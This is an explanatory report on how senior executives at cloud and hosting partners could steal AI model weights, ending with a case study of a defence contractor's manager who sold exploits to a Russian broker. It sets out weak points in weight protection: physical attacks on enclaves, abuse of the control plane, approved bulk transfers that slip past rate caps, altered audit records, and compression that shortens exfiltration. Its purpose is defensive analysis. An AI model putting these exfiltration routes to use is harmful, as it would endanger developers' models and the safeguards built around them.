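# Senior executives at partner firms as a route to the theft of AI models

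## Model weights, partner firms and what an insider is

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do much of their work on machines owned by other companies. Cloud providers house the chips that train and run the models. Other firms make those chips, label training data, test the finished model or resell access to it. Some senior managers at these partners can see, or tell a subordinate to open, material that the developer keeps secret, the most valuable of which is the model itself. A director of a hosting company might copy the model to sell it, or the company might decide to take it and use its directors to do so. Nobody has publicly documented either event with a leading AI model. Most of the evidence comes from court cases in which people of similar rank stole other technology.

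### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They determine how it turns an input into an output, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The American research organisation RAND focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because producing them requires expensive computing power, data and refinements to the training method. An imitator without the weights has to pay for all of these again. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

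Someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and some computing power to run it. Many of the developer's engineers know the architecture, which is the model's internal layout, and a thief might work it out from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, so private use is cheap. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a data centre. A lone executive would therefore probably need a buyer with the machines to use a stolen copy at that scale, whereas a cloud company already has them.

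The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts when people use a model through its website or programming interface, but not when they run a stolen copy. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who hold the weights can undo this training with more training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief could use the model for their own AI research.

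A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model as it was that day, but not the ability to make the next one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion study, treats the ideas behind a model as a separate target because they are scattered across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads.

Free open-weight models reduce the incentive to steal a model already on sale, but much less so for one still inside the developer. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so somebody who can wait will get something comparable for nothing. But Delaney and colleagues point out that developers use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting unknown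 software flaws, in internal use from 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, and at that point did not plan to offer it generally. An intelligence service might pay a great deal for a few months' lead in that kind of ability.

### Which partners hold the weights

A partner firm is an outside company that hosts, supplies or services an AI developer. The types of partner firm differ a good deal in what their executives could steal.

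| Kind of partner firm | Does it hold weights? | What else it has |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Yes, on the machines where models train and run | The buildings, the hardware and the administrators' accounts |
| Hosting firms that run models for other businesses | Yes, their customers' models | Customers' data and login credentials |
| Businesses that buy access | Normally not; they send requests and receive answers | Access keys, prompts and outputs |
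| Outside evaluators and auditors | Normally not, though deeper tests need wider access | Early knowledge of models and of security arrangements |
| Data-labelling vendors | No | Training examples and grading instructions |
| Makers of chips, servers and network equipment | No | Detailed knowledge of the equipment through which the weights pass |

The top two rows matter most, and they are growing in importance. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), organisations are placing weights and other sensitive parts of their AI systems on outside infrastructure, where one small configuration error by the provider can let an attacker in. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, for example, found flaws in the software company SAP's AI platform that exposed customers' private files. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, the speaker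 noted that some weights still sit on researchers' own laptops and expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Doing so is sensible, but it concentrates the copies in the places that partners are most likely to run.

Buyers of access present a smaller danger because a stolen key can be cancelled, unlike stolen weights. Criminals steal buyers' credentials to use models at the victim's expense, which security specialists call LLMjacking. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day.

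Evaluators fall somewhere in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that giving them wider access raises the risk of leaks, and that an evaluator who reviews several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Partner firms also depend on other companies. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, kept its development machines with an outside cloud provider. According to Greig, criminals attacked that provider on 23 October 2026 and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' machines. One of Fireworks' customers was Notion, a maker of workplace software, which then had to tell its customers about the breaches. The security of a Notion user's data could thus depend on the conduct of managers at Fireworks' cloud provider.

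### Insiders and trade secrets

An insider is a person who abuses access or trust that an organisation has given them. Delaney and colleagues mean employees and contractors with privileged access. It is disputed whether a partner firm's executives count, since the developer trusted the firm and may never have heard of the executives.

A senior-executive insider is an insider whose rank lets them give orders, approve exceptions or oversee the people who check them. A junior technician who wants to copy something has to get round a control that a vice-president may be able to waive.

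Most of the known cases depend on trade secret law. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and US federal law also requires that the value come from the secrecy. Unpublished weights easily meet this definition, unlike open weights. Because the owner must take reasonable steps, a developer that left copies with its suppliers on loose terms would weaken its own case in court.

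### Threat models and the RAND scale

Security teams decide what to defend against by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what access they have, what they can do, and which of them the defence is meant to stop. Delaney and colleagues use a similar framework for insiders, based on means, motive and opportunity.

An insider could be the head of operations at a cloud provider that hosts a developer's model. This one person may have no hacking skill, but has authority over the people who run the machines. The executive can instruct the firm's administrators, and so can reach whatever they can. The motive could be money, a grudge, an offer from a rival or pressure from a government.

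Two-party approval, a rule that no one person can carry out a sensitive action alone, does little if the second person reports to the first. Confidential computing is more promising in theory. It uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator, who is the suspect here, cannot read it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needed. In the resulting list of work still to do, confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

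RAND's scale sorts defences by the answer to "who". Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each name the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional criminals who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, and insiders.
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations.
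- **SL5:** the same kind of organisation when it makes the theft a top priority. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to spell out requirements for this level, credits such attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public.

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and asked them how feasible each method of attack would be for each grade of attacker. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

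A partner's executive is hard to place on RAND's scale of security levels. The scale groups insiders of every rank with crime syndicates. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the executive, the attack belongs at SL4 or SL5, even though the same person carries it out. A partner company that steals for itself is harder still to place, because it may have far fewer hackers than a state but owns the building where the weights are kept. RAND also addressed its measures to AI organisations, so they largely leave out how a cloud provider oversees its own senior executives.

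### One executive, or the whole company

Two events can look alike from the developer's side. In one, an executive steals for private gain, as the general manager of the contractor Trenchant did when he sold its secrets. The partner firm is then a victim too, so its security staff, auditors and lawyers have good reason to catch the thief, even if the executive's rank makes that slow and unpleasant.

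In the other case, the partner company itself wants the technology, and its executives carry out or order the theft as part of their jobs. The people who would normally report a theft work for the company committing it. Better vetting of individual managers achieves very little, because they are loyal to that company. The developer has to rely on protections the partner does not control, such as encryption keys that only the developer holds, outside audits, and the threat of a lawsuit or a lost contract.

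In practice, the distinction between an executive who steals alone and one who steals for the firm is not always clear. An executive may take a secret to benefit a division without telling the board, and a company that profited from a theft has an obvious interest in saying the culprit acted alone. The distinction still matters because a defence against one kind of theft can be useless against the other.

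### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". But they listed other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into the email systems of Microsoft, a major host of other developers' models.

RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft, because both models seem to have leaked through people who had permission to use them. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The Mistral leak is the closest recorded case to a theft through a partner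 firm, though nothing suggests that the employee was senior or wanted money.

Two breaches at Fireworks in October 2026 qualify the December 2025 finding. In the first, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's admission that for some accounts this affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes the last item as incomplete model weights. So outsiders have reached at least partial weights at a partner firm. However, they were criminals rather than executives, the models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and neither source mentions a leading developer's model. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's complete weights, by an executive or by anyone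 else.

That lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Fireworks found the first breach on 6 October and, as 林 reports, initially detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It corrected that finding a month later. A senior person who copied weights under cover of ordinary business would leave fewer traces than a gang with stolen credentials, and a developer that discovered the theft might prefer not to disclose it.

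Evidence on how executives steal, what they are paid and how long they go undetected therefore has to come from industries where prosecutors have already brought cases, chiefly chipmaking and defence. These cases are an imperfect guide to the theft of model weights, partly because they include only thieves who were caught. The stolen material also differs. A chipmaking process, like the algorithmic insights RAND describes, is spread across thousands of documents and engineers' memories. A model's weights are a single set of files, several terabytes in size, which makes them simpler to copy whole but easier to detect in transit.

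## What a partner's senior executive can reach

Some of the companies that hold leading developers' weights also build rival models. The blogger elsiejang1 noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to work with all three major cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Google makes Gemini, Amazon makes the Nova models, and Microsoft has begun to train its own models.

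Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years and has a licence to use its models, so a Microsoft executive who wanted one could normally get it through the contract. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic and sell access to its model, Claude, through their clouds. As far as is publicly known, neither company has a right to take the weights for its own research. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was renting machines from Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft.

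Each extra company that hosts the weights puts more senior people within reach of them, and often adds a different kind of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, each with its own security features. elsiejang1 argues that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

How much the host's staff can do also depends on what the developer has bought. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular), describes two arrangements. The developer can rent machines, storage and key management and build its own service on them, or the cloud provider can run the service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI. In the second arrangement, the provider's engineers may also operate the software that loads the weights.

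### From the developer to the running server

Developers often train on rented machines, so the weights enter a partner's buildings before training ends. They are unencrypted there unless the developer has taken special measures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only the stage after training, when the finished model answers requests, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. They also note that an unencrypted copy normally exists in the developer's own storage until someone encrypts it. For the most dangerous models, they suggest destroying that copy immediately after encryption.

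The developer then places an encrypted copy in the partner's storage. Staff who run the storage can copy the file but cannot use it without the key. A thief might still keep the copy in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later.

The security of the weights depends largely on who controls the decryption key. When a server needs the model, its hardware measures the software that has loaded and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation. A key management service compares the attestation with its list of approved software. If they match, the service sends the key in a form that only the server's protected environment can open. Nobody at the partner types a password or sees the key, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever can edit the access policy, which includes the list of approved software, can technically decrypt the weights.

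The developer has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider "essentially has access to it", over the network and in the building. If the developer instead runs the service on a machine it controls, perhaps at a different provider, the host can no longer edit the policy, but the developer has to build and secure the service itself and connect to it over an outside network. The service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's top two security levels effectively require this arrangement, though it is awkward to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

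Once the server has the key, it has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large models. The weights are most exposed while decrypted. According to *Security Model*, a customer guide from the AI developer Cohere, an infrastructure provider can "read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing prevents it.

Confidential computing has to cover the AI chips as well as the server's main processor, because the weights travel between them. Nvidia's H100 chips can decrypt the weights internally, but Google's TPUs could not when elsiejang1 wrote. If a chip can't do this, a developer can attach it to the processor's protected environment, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this is not completely secure. They also leave the connections between AI chips out of scope, although a large model runs on many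 chips at once.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this any developer has built. *Confidential Inference Systems* sets out principles but does not describe what Anthropic runs. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises it for offering no deployable implementation, and adds that closed code makes Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute, difficult to verify. The idea is at least taken seriously commercially, as NVIDIA publishes a reference design that lets a developer keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises.

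The table below shows how a partner firm typically divides work if it has not adopted stricter arrangements. Job titles vary between firms.

| Stage | Machine | Keys | Network | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rented machines | Technicians, server administrators | Often irrelevant, since the weights are in plain form | Network engineers | The partner's security staff, for the building and hardware |
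| Encrypted copy in storage | Storage administrators | Staff of the key service, if the partner runs it | Network engineers, who also move copies between sites | Storage and security staff |
| Release of the key | Operators of the key service | The same operators, and anyone who can edit the access policy | Network engineers | Operators, and the developer for its own account |
| Running server | Technicians, server administrators | Only the protected environment, if there is one | Network engineers | Monitoring and security staff |

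Cloud companies separate the machines that do customers' work from the control plane, the administrative system staff use to create and configure those machines. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes this separation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where staff cannot log in to a customer's machine, somebody may still be able to use the control plane to duplicate the machine or change its security policy.

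### Three powers of rank

A senior executive probably does not appear in the table, since a vice-president for infrastructure does not replace memory modules or administer storage. But the people who do appear there report, through layers of managers, to one person who is responsible for all of them. Rank gives that person personal credentials, the authority to give subordinates orders, and control over exceptions, records and audits.

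The simplest route is a personal login that opens the right machines. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of their review for the British security consultancy NCC Group, observe that a hierarchy of access develops naturally in some organisations. A few administrators can enter most systems, often including those that control access to the rest. The founders of a small hosting firm may well have this access.

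Large clouds try to keep rank from determining access. At AWS, according to Redford and Kuan, an operator's permission covers particular commands on particular machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period, and a colleague must review changes to anyone's permissions. A thief who uses their own login therefore still faces nearly every control on the way to the model. The key service will not release keys to an unapproved machine, and the logs should record the attempt.

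An executive can reach more by giving orders to employees than by acting personally. Passwords, badges and two-party approval check that authorized people are acting, and employees following an executive's orders are authorized. Quotas do not help much either if the executive can split the request among ten employees, although each of them is a potential witness.

An executive's order cannot defeat a control that no employee of the partner can override. If the AI developer runs the key service, for example, nobody at the partner can make it release a key. A platform with no command for reading customers' memory is nearly as good, provided that nobody can order the engineers to write one. Redford and Kuan concluded that AWS's procedures would stop even one of the platform's own developers from slipping in unauthorised functions. But those procedures may not stop an executive who has the power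 to authorise the function.

Control over exceptions, records and audits is probably a senior executive's most dangerous power. Every large system accumulates exceptions: a policy someone loosened during an outage, an alarm someone silenced because it kept going off, a retired environment that can still request keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic single out retired environments, since one with a known flaw can become a way in. Someone senior decides how long these exceptions last. The partner also keeps the records of who entered the building and what administrators did there, and the developer sees only what the partner passes on. The partner often chooses the outside auditors and decides what they examine.

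An executive with this power could weaken a control before a theft and alter the paperwork afterwards. The controls that would still work are those whose records are kept outside the partner firm. A developer that runs its own key service has its own log of every decryption. It can also keep the service disconnected until a server needs the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models, so that requests at any other time fail. Two-party approval also works again if the second approver is employed by the developer, because the partner's executive has no authority over that person.

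### The Nitro claims

AWS makes the unusually strong public claim that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to its underlying servers, read the memory of a customer's machine or open that machine's encrypted storage. The servers run on the Nitro System, a combination of custom hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017. AWS says that staff doing maintenance, "including those with the highest privileges", can use only a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

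This makes subtle faults harder for AWS to diagnose, because its engineers cannot inspect the live server and have to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware at the customer's request. AWS probably would not accept that difficulty if the restriction were only a marketing claim.

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review seven such claims, including that no employee can log in to a server, that the system logs every use of the administrative commands, and that no employee can put code directly onto a server. Redford and Kuan judged that the design fully supports all seven, and found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections and no other way in. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a post by AWS vice-president Liguori, quotes their conclusion that they "found no gaps" that would compromise the claims.

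This is good evidence about an executive who relies on personal credentials or on orders to operators, but weaker evidence about everything else. Redford and Kuan worked from interviews with AWS engineers and documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and say they cannot confirm that the real system matches the design. They left out the hypervisor (the software that divides a server between customers), the Nitro cards themselves, the wider control plane and physical security. They also either excluded or deferred the question of how well the hardware would withstand an attacker with physical access to it.

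As part of their case, Redford and Kuan argue that AWS employees have no reason to want customers' data, and that accessing it would run against the company's business goals. This argument is persuasive for a bank's payroll records but less so for a competitor's model. They wrote in April 2023, a few months before Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic. If the company itself wanted a model's weights, the argument would fail, and there would be less reason to trust the procedures.

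### What physical access changes

Oliver Habryka, who runs the American nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, took the opposing view in November 2025, during a dispute over whether Anthropic had promised to stop such executives. He argued that a team backed by a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have practically unlimited physical access to machines running Claude. The executive's company owns the building, keeps the entry records and decides which machine receives a new copy of the model. Habryka believed that ordinary data-centre hardware could not withstand that kind of access, and that a moderately skilled team could read the unencrypted weights from a typical rack.

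Habryka also reads Anthropic's paper on confidential inference as an admission that current data centres fall short. This inference is weak because Pattern Labs and Anthropic list requirements without saying which data centres meet them. Another objection is that someone standing next to a server can't necessarily read its data, and that cloud companies already run facilities for the US government's classified work, so they know how to guard against insiders. Habryka answers that Claude appears to run in ordinary data centres as well as classified ones.

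Recent hardware research mostly supports Habryka. In October 2025 a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments that Intel and AMD build into server processors. With physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted cryptographic keys, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The keys also let them defeat attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, so a workload could pass as protected while running unprotected.

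*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device with $159 worth of parts that an intruder can install in minutes. The rest of the attack happens in software, so the intruder needs only one visit. On Intel's current technology, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and forged the attestation that is meant to reveal tampering. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that reading the memory worked only in Intel's default mode, not in a stricter optional one. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who might get the necessary access.

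Intel and AMD replied to the 2025 attacks that physical access falls outside what their products defend against, and according to SC Media neither planned a fix for TEE.fail. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains why. The design treats the cloud company as untrusted when it operates the server's software but as trusted when it controls the building, and the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out. This is a consistent account of the product, but it means that a developer worried about its host's executives still depends on the good behaviour of the company those executives run.

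DDRop also requires control of the server's software and a short visit to the machine, which a cloud company normally gives to an administrator and a technician respectively. A manager in charge of both teams could combine the two, which is a good reason to treat rank as a separate risk. But Nitro is not among the systems that either research team broke, and neither claims to have taken a leading model's weights from a working data centre. If AWS's claims hold, its staff lack the software control that DDRop requires. No public test shows how well a Nitro server would withstand a well-equipped team with days to work on it.

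Attestation also does not show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator can produce a valid attestation from hardware in its possession. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported a related finding by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, and none of the seven countermeasures the team tested prevented it.

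*Proof of Cloud* proposes that the cloud provider sign a certificate for each of its machines, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly has organisations vouch for their own hardware. Both would help against a small operator posing as a reputable cloud, but not against an executive of the reputable cloud, since the people who vouch for the machines work for the same company as the executive.

RAND's top two security levels call for hardware that resists physical attack. A developer could also ask for camera footage and entry records that the partner cannot alter. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had either safeguard, or that it could check whether the footage showed the right machines.

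### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who has the unencrypted weights still has to move them out, which takes time because the files are large. At 10 megabits a second, one terabyte takes a little over nine days to send, and a three-terabyte model takes about four weeks. A developer can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and hope to notice the theft before it is complete.

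A service that mainly sends text can work within the cap. Ten megabits a second is roughly 400 pages of plain text every second, enough for more than three million people reading ten pages a day. Images, voice and video need far more, and raising the cap to serve customers would also let a thief copy the weights out faster. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could also compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days.

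A senior insider can avoid the cap altogether. Partners routinely move weights in bulk because a new model has to reach data centres in many regions, and waiting weeks for each one would be impractical. Somebody therefore has the authority to open a faster route. At 10 gigabits a second, the same terabyte takes about 13 minutes. If the executive can approve such a transfer, the stolen copy leaves with the right paperwork and looks like a routine delivery to staff who watch for unusual traffic.

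The remedy is to separate the two kinds of traffic. Bulk transfers should carry only weights encrypted with a key that the partner does not hold, so that the fast route is of little use to anyone there. The cap can then apply without exceptions to the machines that hold unencrypted weights, and changing it can require the developer's consent.

Even a perfect cap limits only what leaves over the network. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief is not a physical insider and so cannot copy the weights to a USB drive. That assumption does not hold for an executive who can authorise the removal of equipment from a data centre. To guard against such an executive, the developer depends on the partner's own record of what left the building.

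## The Trenchant case, in which a contractor's general manager sold its secrets

Peter Williams, an Australian who ran a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, carried its most valuable software out of a secure network on a portable drive and sold it to a Russian broker. He did this eight times between 2022 and 2025. When his employer learned of a leak, it put him in charge of finding the source. Williams pleaded guilty, so the evidence was never tested at trial, but he accepted the main facts in court papers, and the order of events is unusually clear.

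### Trenchant and its products

Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris, looks for flaws in widely used software and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into phones, browsers and other systems. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which rely on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 from two firms it had bought, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article by Kim Zetter in Zero Day that draws on the court filings, reports that Azimuth made the tool the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016. Trenchant's products were meant only for the US government and selected allies.

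Williams had a background that vetting officers like. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, on a team that searched security products for hidden flaws before the government used them on classified networks. By 2016 he had joined one of the firms that became Trenchant.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, to keep outside hackers from reaching it. Williams had "super user" access, which let him view all the data on the network, including the hacking tools, as well as the logs and other users' activity. Large cloud companies try to separate access to secrets from access to the records of who has opened them, because someone with both is very hard to supervise.

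### The sales

In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account in the name of John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that buys exploits and resells them to customers outside NATO. The company advertises that the Russian government is one of its customers. Prosecutors said Williams chose it because it paid the most.

Williams's first contract was worth about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. The court papers identify the stolen products only as Items 1 to 8. Each had its own written contract, which generally promised a payment once the buyer had checked that the code worked and more money for as long as it kept working. An exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so buyers want updates. In one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

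In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits. On 4 December Williams signed a contract to sell Item 2 for $2 million, a price the court papers describe as consistent with the advertisement.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* summarises the Statement of Offense, the prosecutors' account of the facts published with the plea. Williams copied code from the secure network at Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company before sending it on. The contracts totalled more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

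At some point Williams recognised code he "wrote and sold" in use by a broker in South Korea. The phrase suggests that he had written some of the stolen software himself. The discovery meant that the Russian buyer, Operation Zero, was probably passing the tools on, and that he could not know who would end up with them. He sold Operation Zero at least one more tool afterwards.

### The inquiry that Williams oversaw

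Trenchant made Williams its general manager in October 2024. That month, the FBI warned the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Trenchant assigned a trusted investigator to an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. Williams was a natural choice because he ran the unit and nobody seems to have suspected him.

The inquiry confirmed that an unauthorised seller abroad was offering a component of one of Trenchant's products. But it concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an air-gapped device. Trenchant gave these results to the FBI in November.

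Three months later Trenchant summoned one of its developers to the London office for what he believed was a team-building exercise. There, on a video call, Williams told him that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. The company took his devices and later dismissed him. By his account, Williams never gave a reason for the dismissal, and the developer learned from colleagues that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told the news site TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. He called himself a scapegoat, according to the security analyst Uren (2025) in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*.

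Prosecutors said that Williams stood idly by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct, but nobody has established that Williams framed him. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* raises the possibility of deliberate misdirection, but notes that the court documents do not address it and that it is unclear whether the stolen items included any Chrome exploits.

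He may not have needed to do much. An investigator who reports to the culprit has to ask him for permission to look into his conduct, and it is far more comfortable to suspect a junior employee who has broken a rule about internet access than the head of the company.

Williams had signed at least two of the contracts before his promotion, so he already had access to the code. The promotion gave him authority over the people looking for the thief. He continued selling the code even though he presumably knew what they had found, what they had told the FBI and whom they suspected.

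In June 2025, Williams agreed to sell Item 8 for $500,000, with $300,000 due that month and two further payments of $100,000. He sent the code to the buyer a few days before he was due to speak to the FBI. He also closed on a house in Washington for about $1.5 million, including a $300,000 cash down payment.

### How the FBI established his guilt

The FBI had begun its own investigation in November 2024 and interviewed Trenchant's employees, including Williams, who met agents voluntarily on 2 July 2025. He told them he thought somebody with access to an air-gapped network had probably copied code from it onto a phone or an external drive without setting off an alarm. He later admitted that he had taken the code this way himself.

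Williams returned for a second interview at Trenchant's Washington office on 6 August, still expecting more money for Item 8. Other agents were about to search his house. For about an hour the interviewers asked him what he knew about Operation Zero and whether he could help them further, and he still feigned ignorance. Then they showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts with the broker, and evidence that he had used the anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant dismissed him the same day.

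All of this evidence came from the sale and, as far as Zero Day reports, none came from Trenchant's own logs, although an employee had been copying secret code from the network for three years. The company had evidently not found the thefts in its records, and it learned of the leak only from the FBI. By then Williams had been selling for 30 months, and it took another ten to catch him.

His habits helped the investigators a good deal. He signed a contract for every item, took payment through several cryptocurrency accounts and moved the money into his own bank accounts. His pseudonym did not protect him once agents had the other records. Someone who sold only once, to a buyer who kept quiet, would have left much less evidence.

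### Plea, sentence and sanctions

Prosecutors charged Williams on 14 October 2025 in a criminal information, a document that can replace a grand jury indictment if the defendant agrees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) contains two counts of theft of trade secrets, one for Items 1 to 7 and one for Item 8. It also lists the property the government wanted him to forfeit, including the house, several accounts, jewellery and 22 watches, seven of which were replicas.

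Williams had already signed a plea agreement when he pleaded guilty in open court on 29 October. Each count carried a maximum of ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes the judge's view that stealing from such a company "necessarily implicates national security". CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of any wrongdoing.

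It took longer to decide how much Williams owed his former employer. The government put the loss at $35 million and wanted him to repay all of it. Williams told the FBI that just two of the eight items were worth about $35 million, and he admitted in his plea agreement to causing a loss of that size.

This is a weak basis for a valuation, even though Williams knew the products well. The company's own figures are secret because the court sealed its impact statement and another from the US intelligence agencies. Williams's lawyer complained that the defence received a summary of the losses only the day before sentencing and had no proper chance to question it.

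In May 2026 the court cancelled the restitution hearing and ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris. Zero Day reports that his restitution now totals $11.3 million, including $1.3 million he had already agreed to repay. The total is less than a third of what prosecutors wanted, but more than eight times what the broker is known to have paid him.

On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury and State Department imposed sanctions on the buyer, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. They also sanctioned a company that Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get round earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Treasury sanctioned several associates as well, including an alleged member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang.

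The State Department's sanctions were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which penalises people who knowingly benefit from serious thefts of American trade secrets. Officials also confirmed that Operation Zero had passed some of the stolen tools to other unauthorised users, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*.

Sanctions freeze any property the broker has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with the broker. They won't bring back the tools, and a Russian company that sells to the Russian government can probably withstand them. They may do more to deter future sellers, who would risk prosecution for violating sanctions as well as for theft.

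### The defence's account and the prosecution's answer

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020 and had been under great pressure at work. His wife said he travelled constantly, supported his staff through a restructuring, was the family's only earner and refused to step back when she urged him to. His brother mentioned serious money worries. Williams acknowledged that none of this had caused his crimes, but said it explained his poor judgement.

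Prosecutors responded that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. They argued that if he was short of money, it was because he spent beyond even that income. The U.S. Department of Justice calculated that he spent more than $715,000 on luxury holidays in those years, and he also bought a Tesla, a Porsche and jewellery. His lawyer replied that the spending was meant to make up for his time away from his wife and children.

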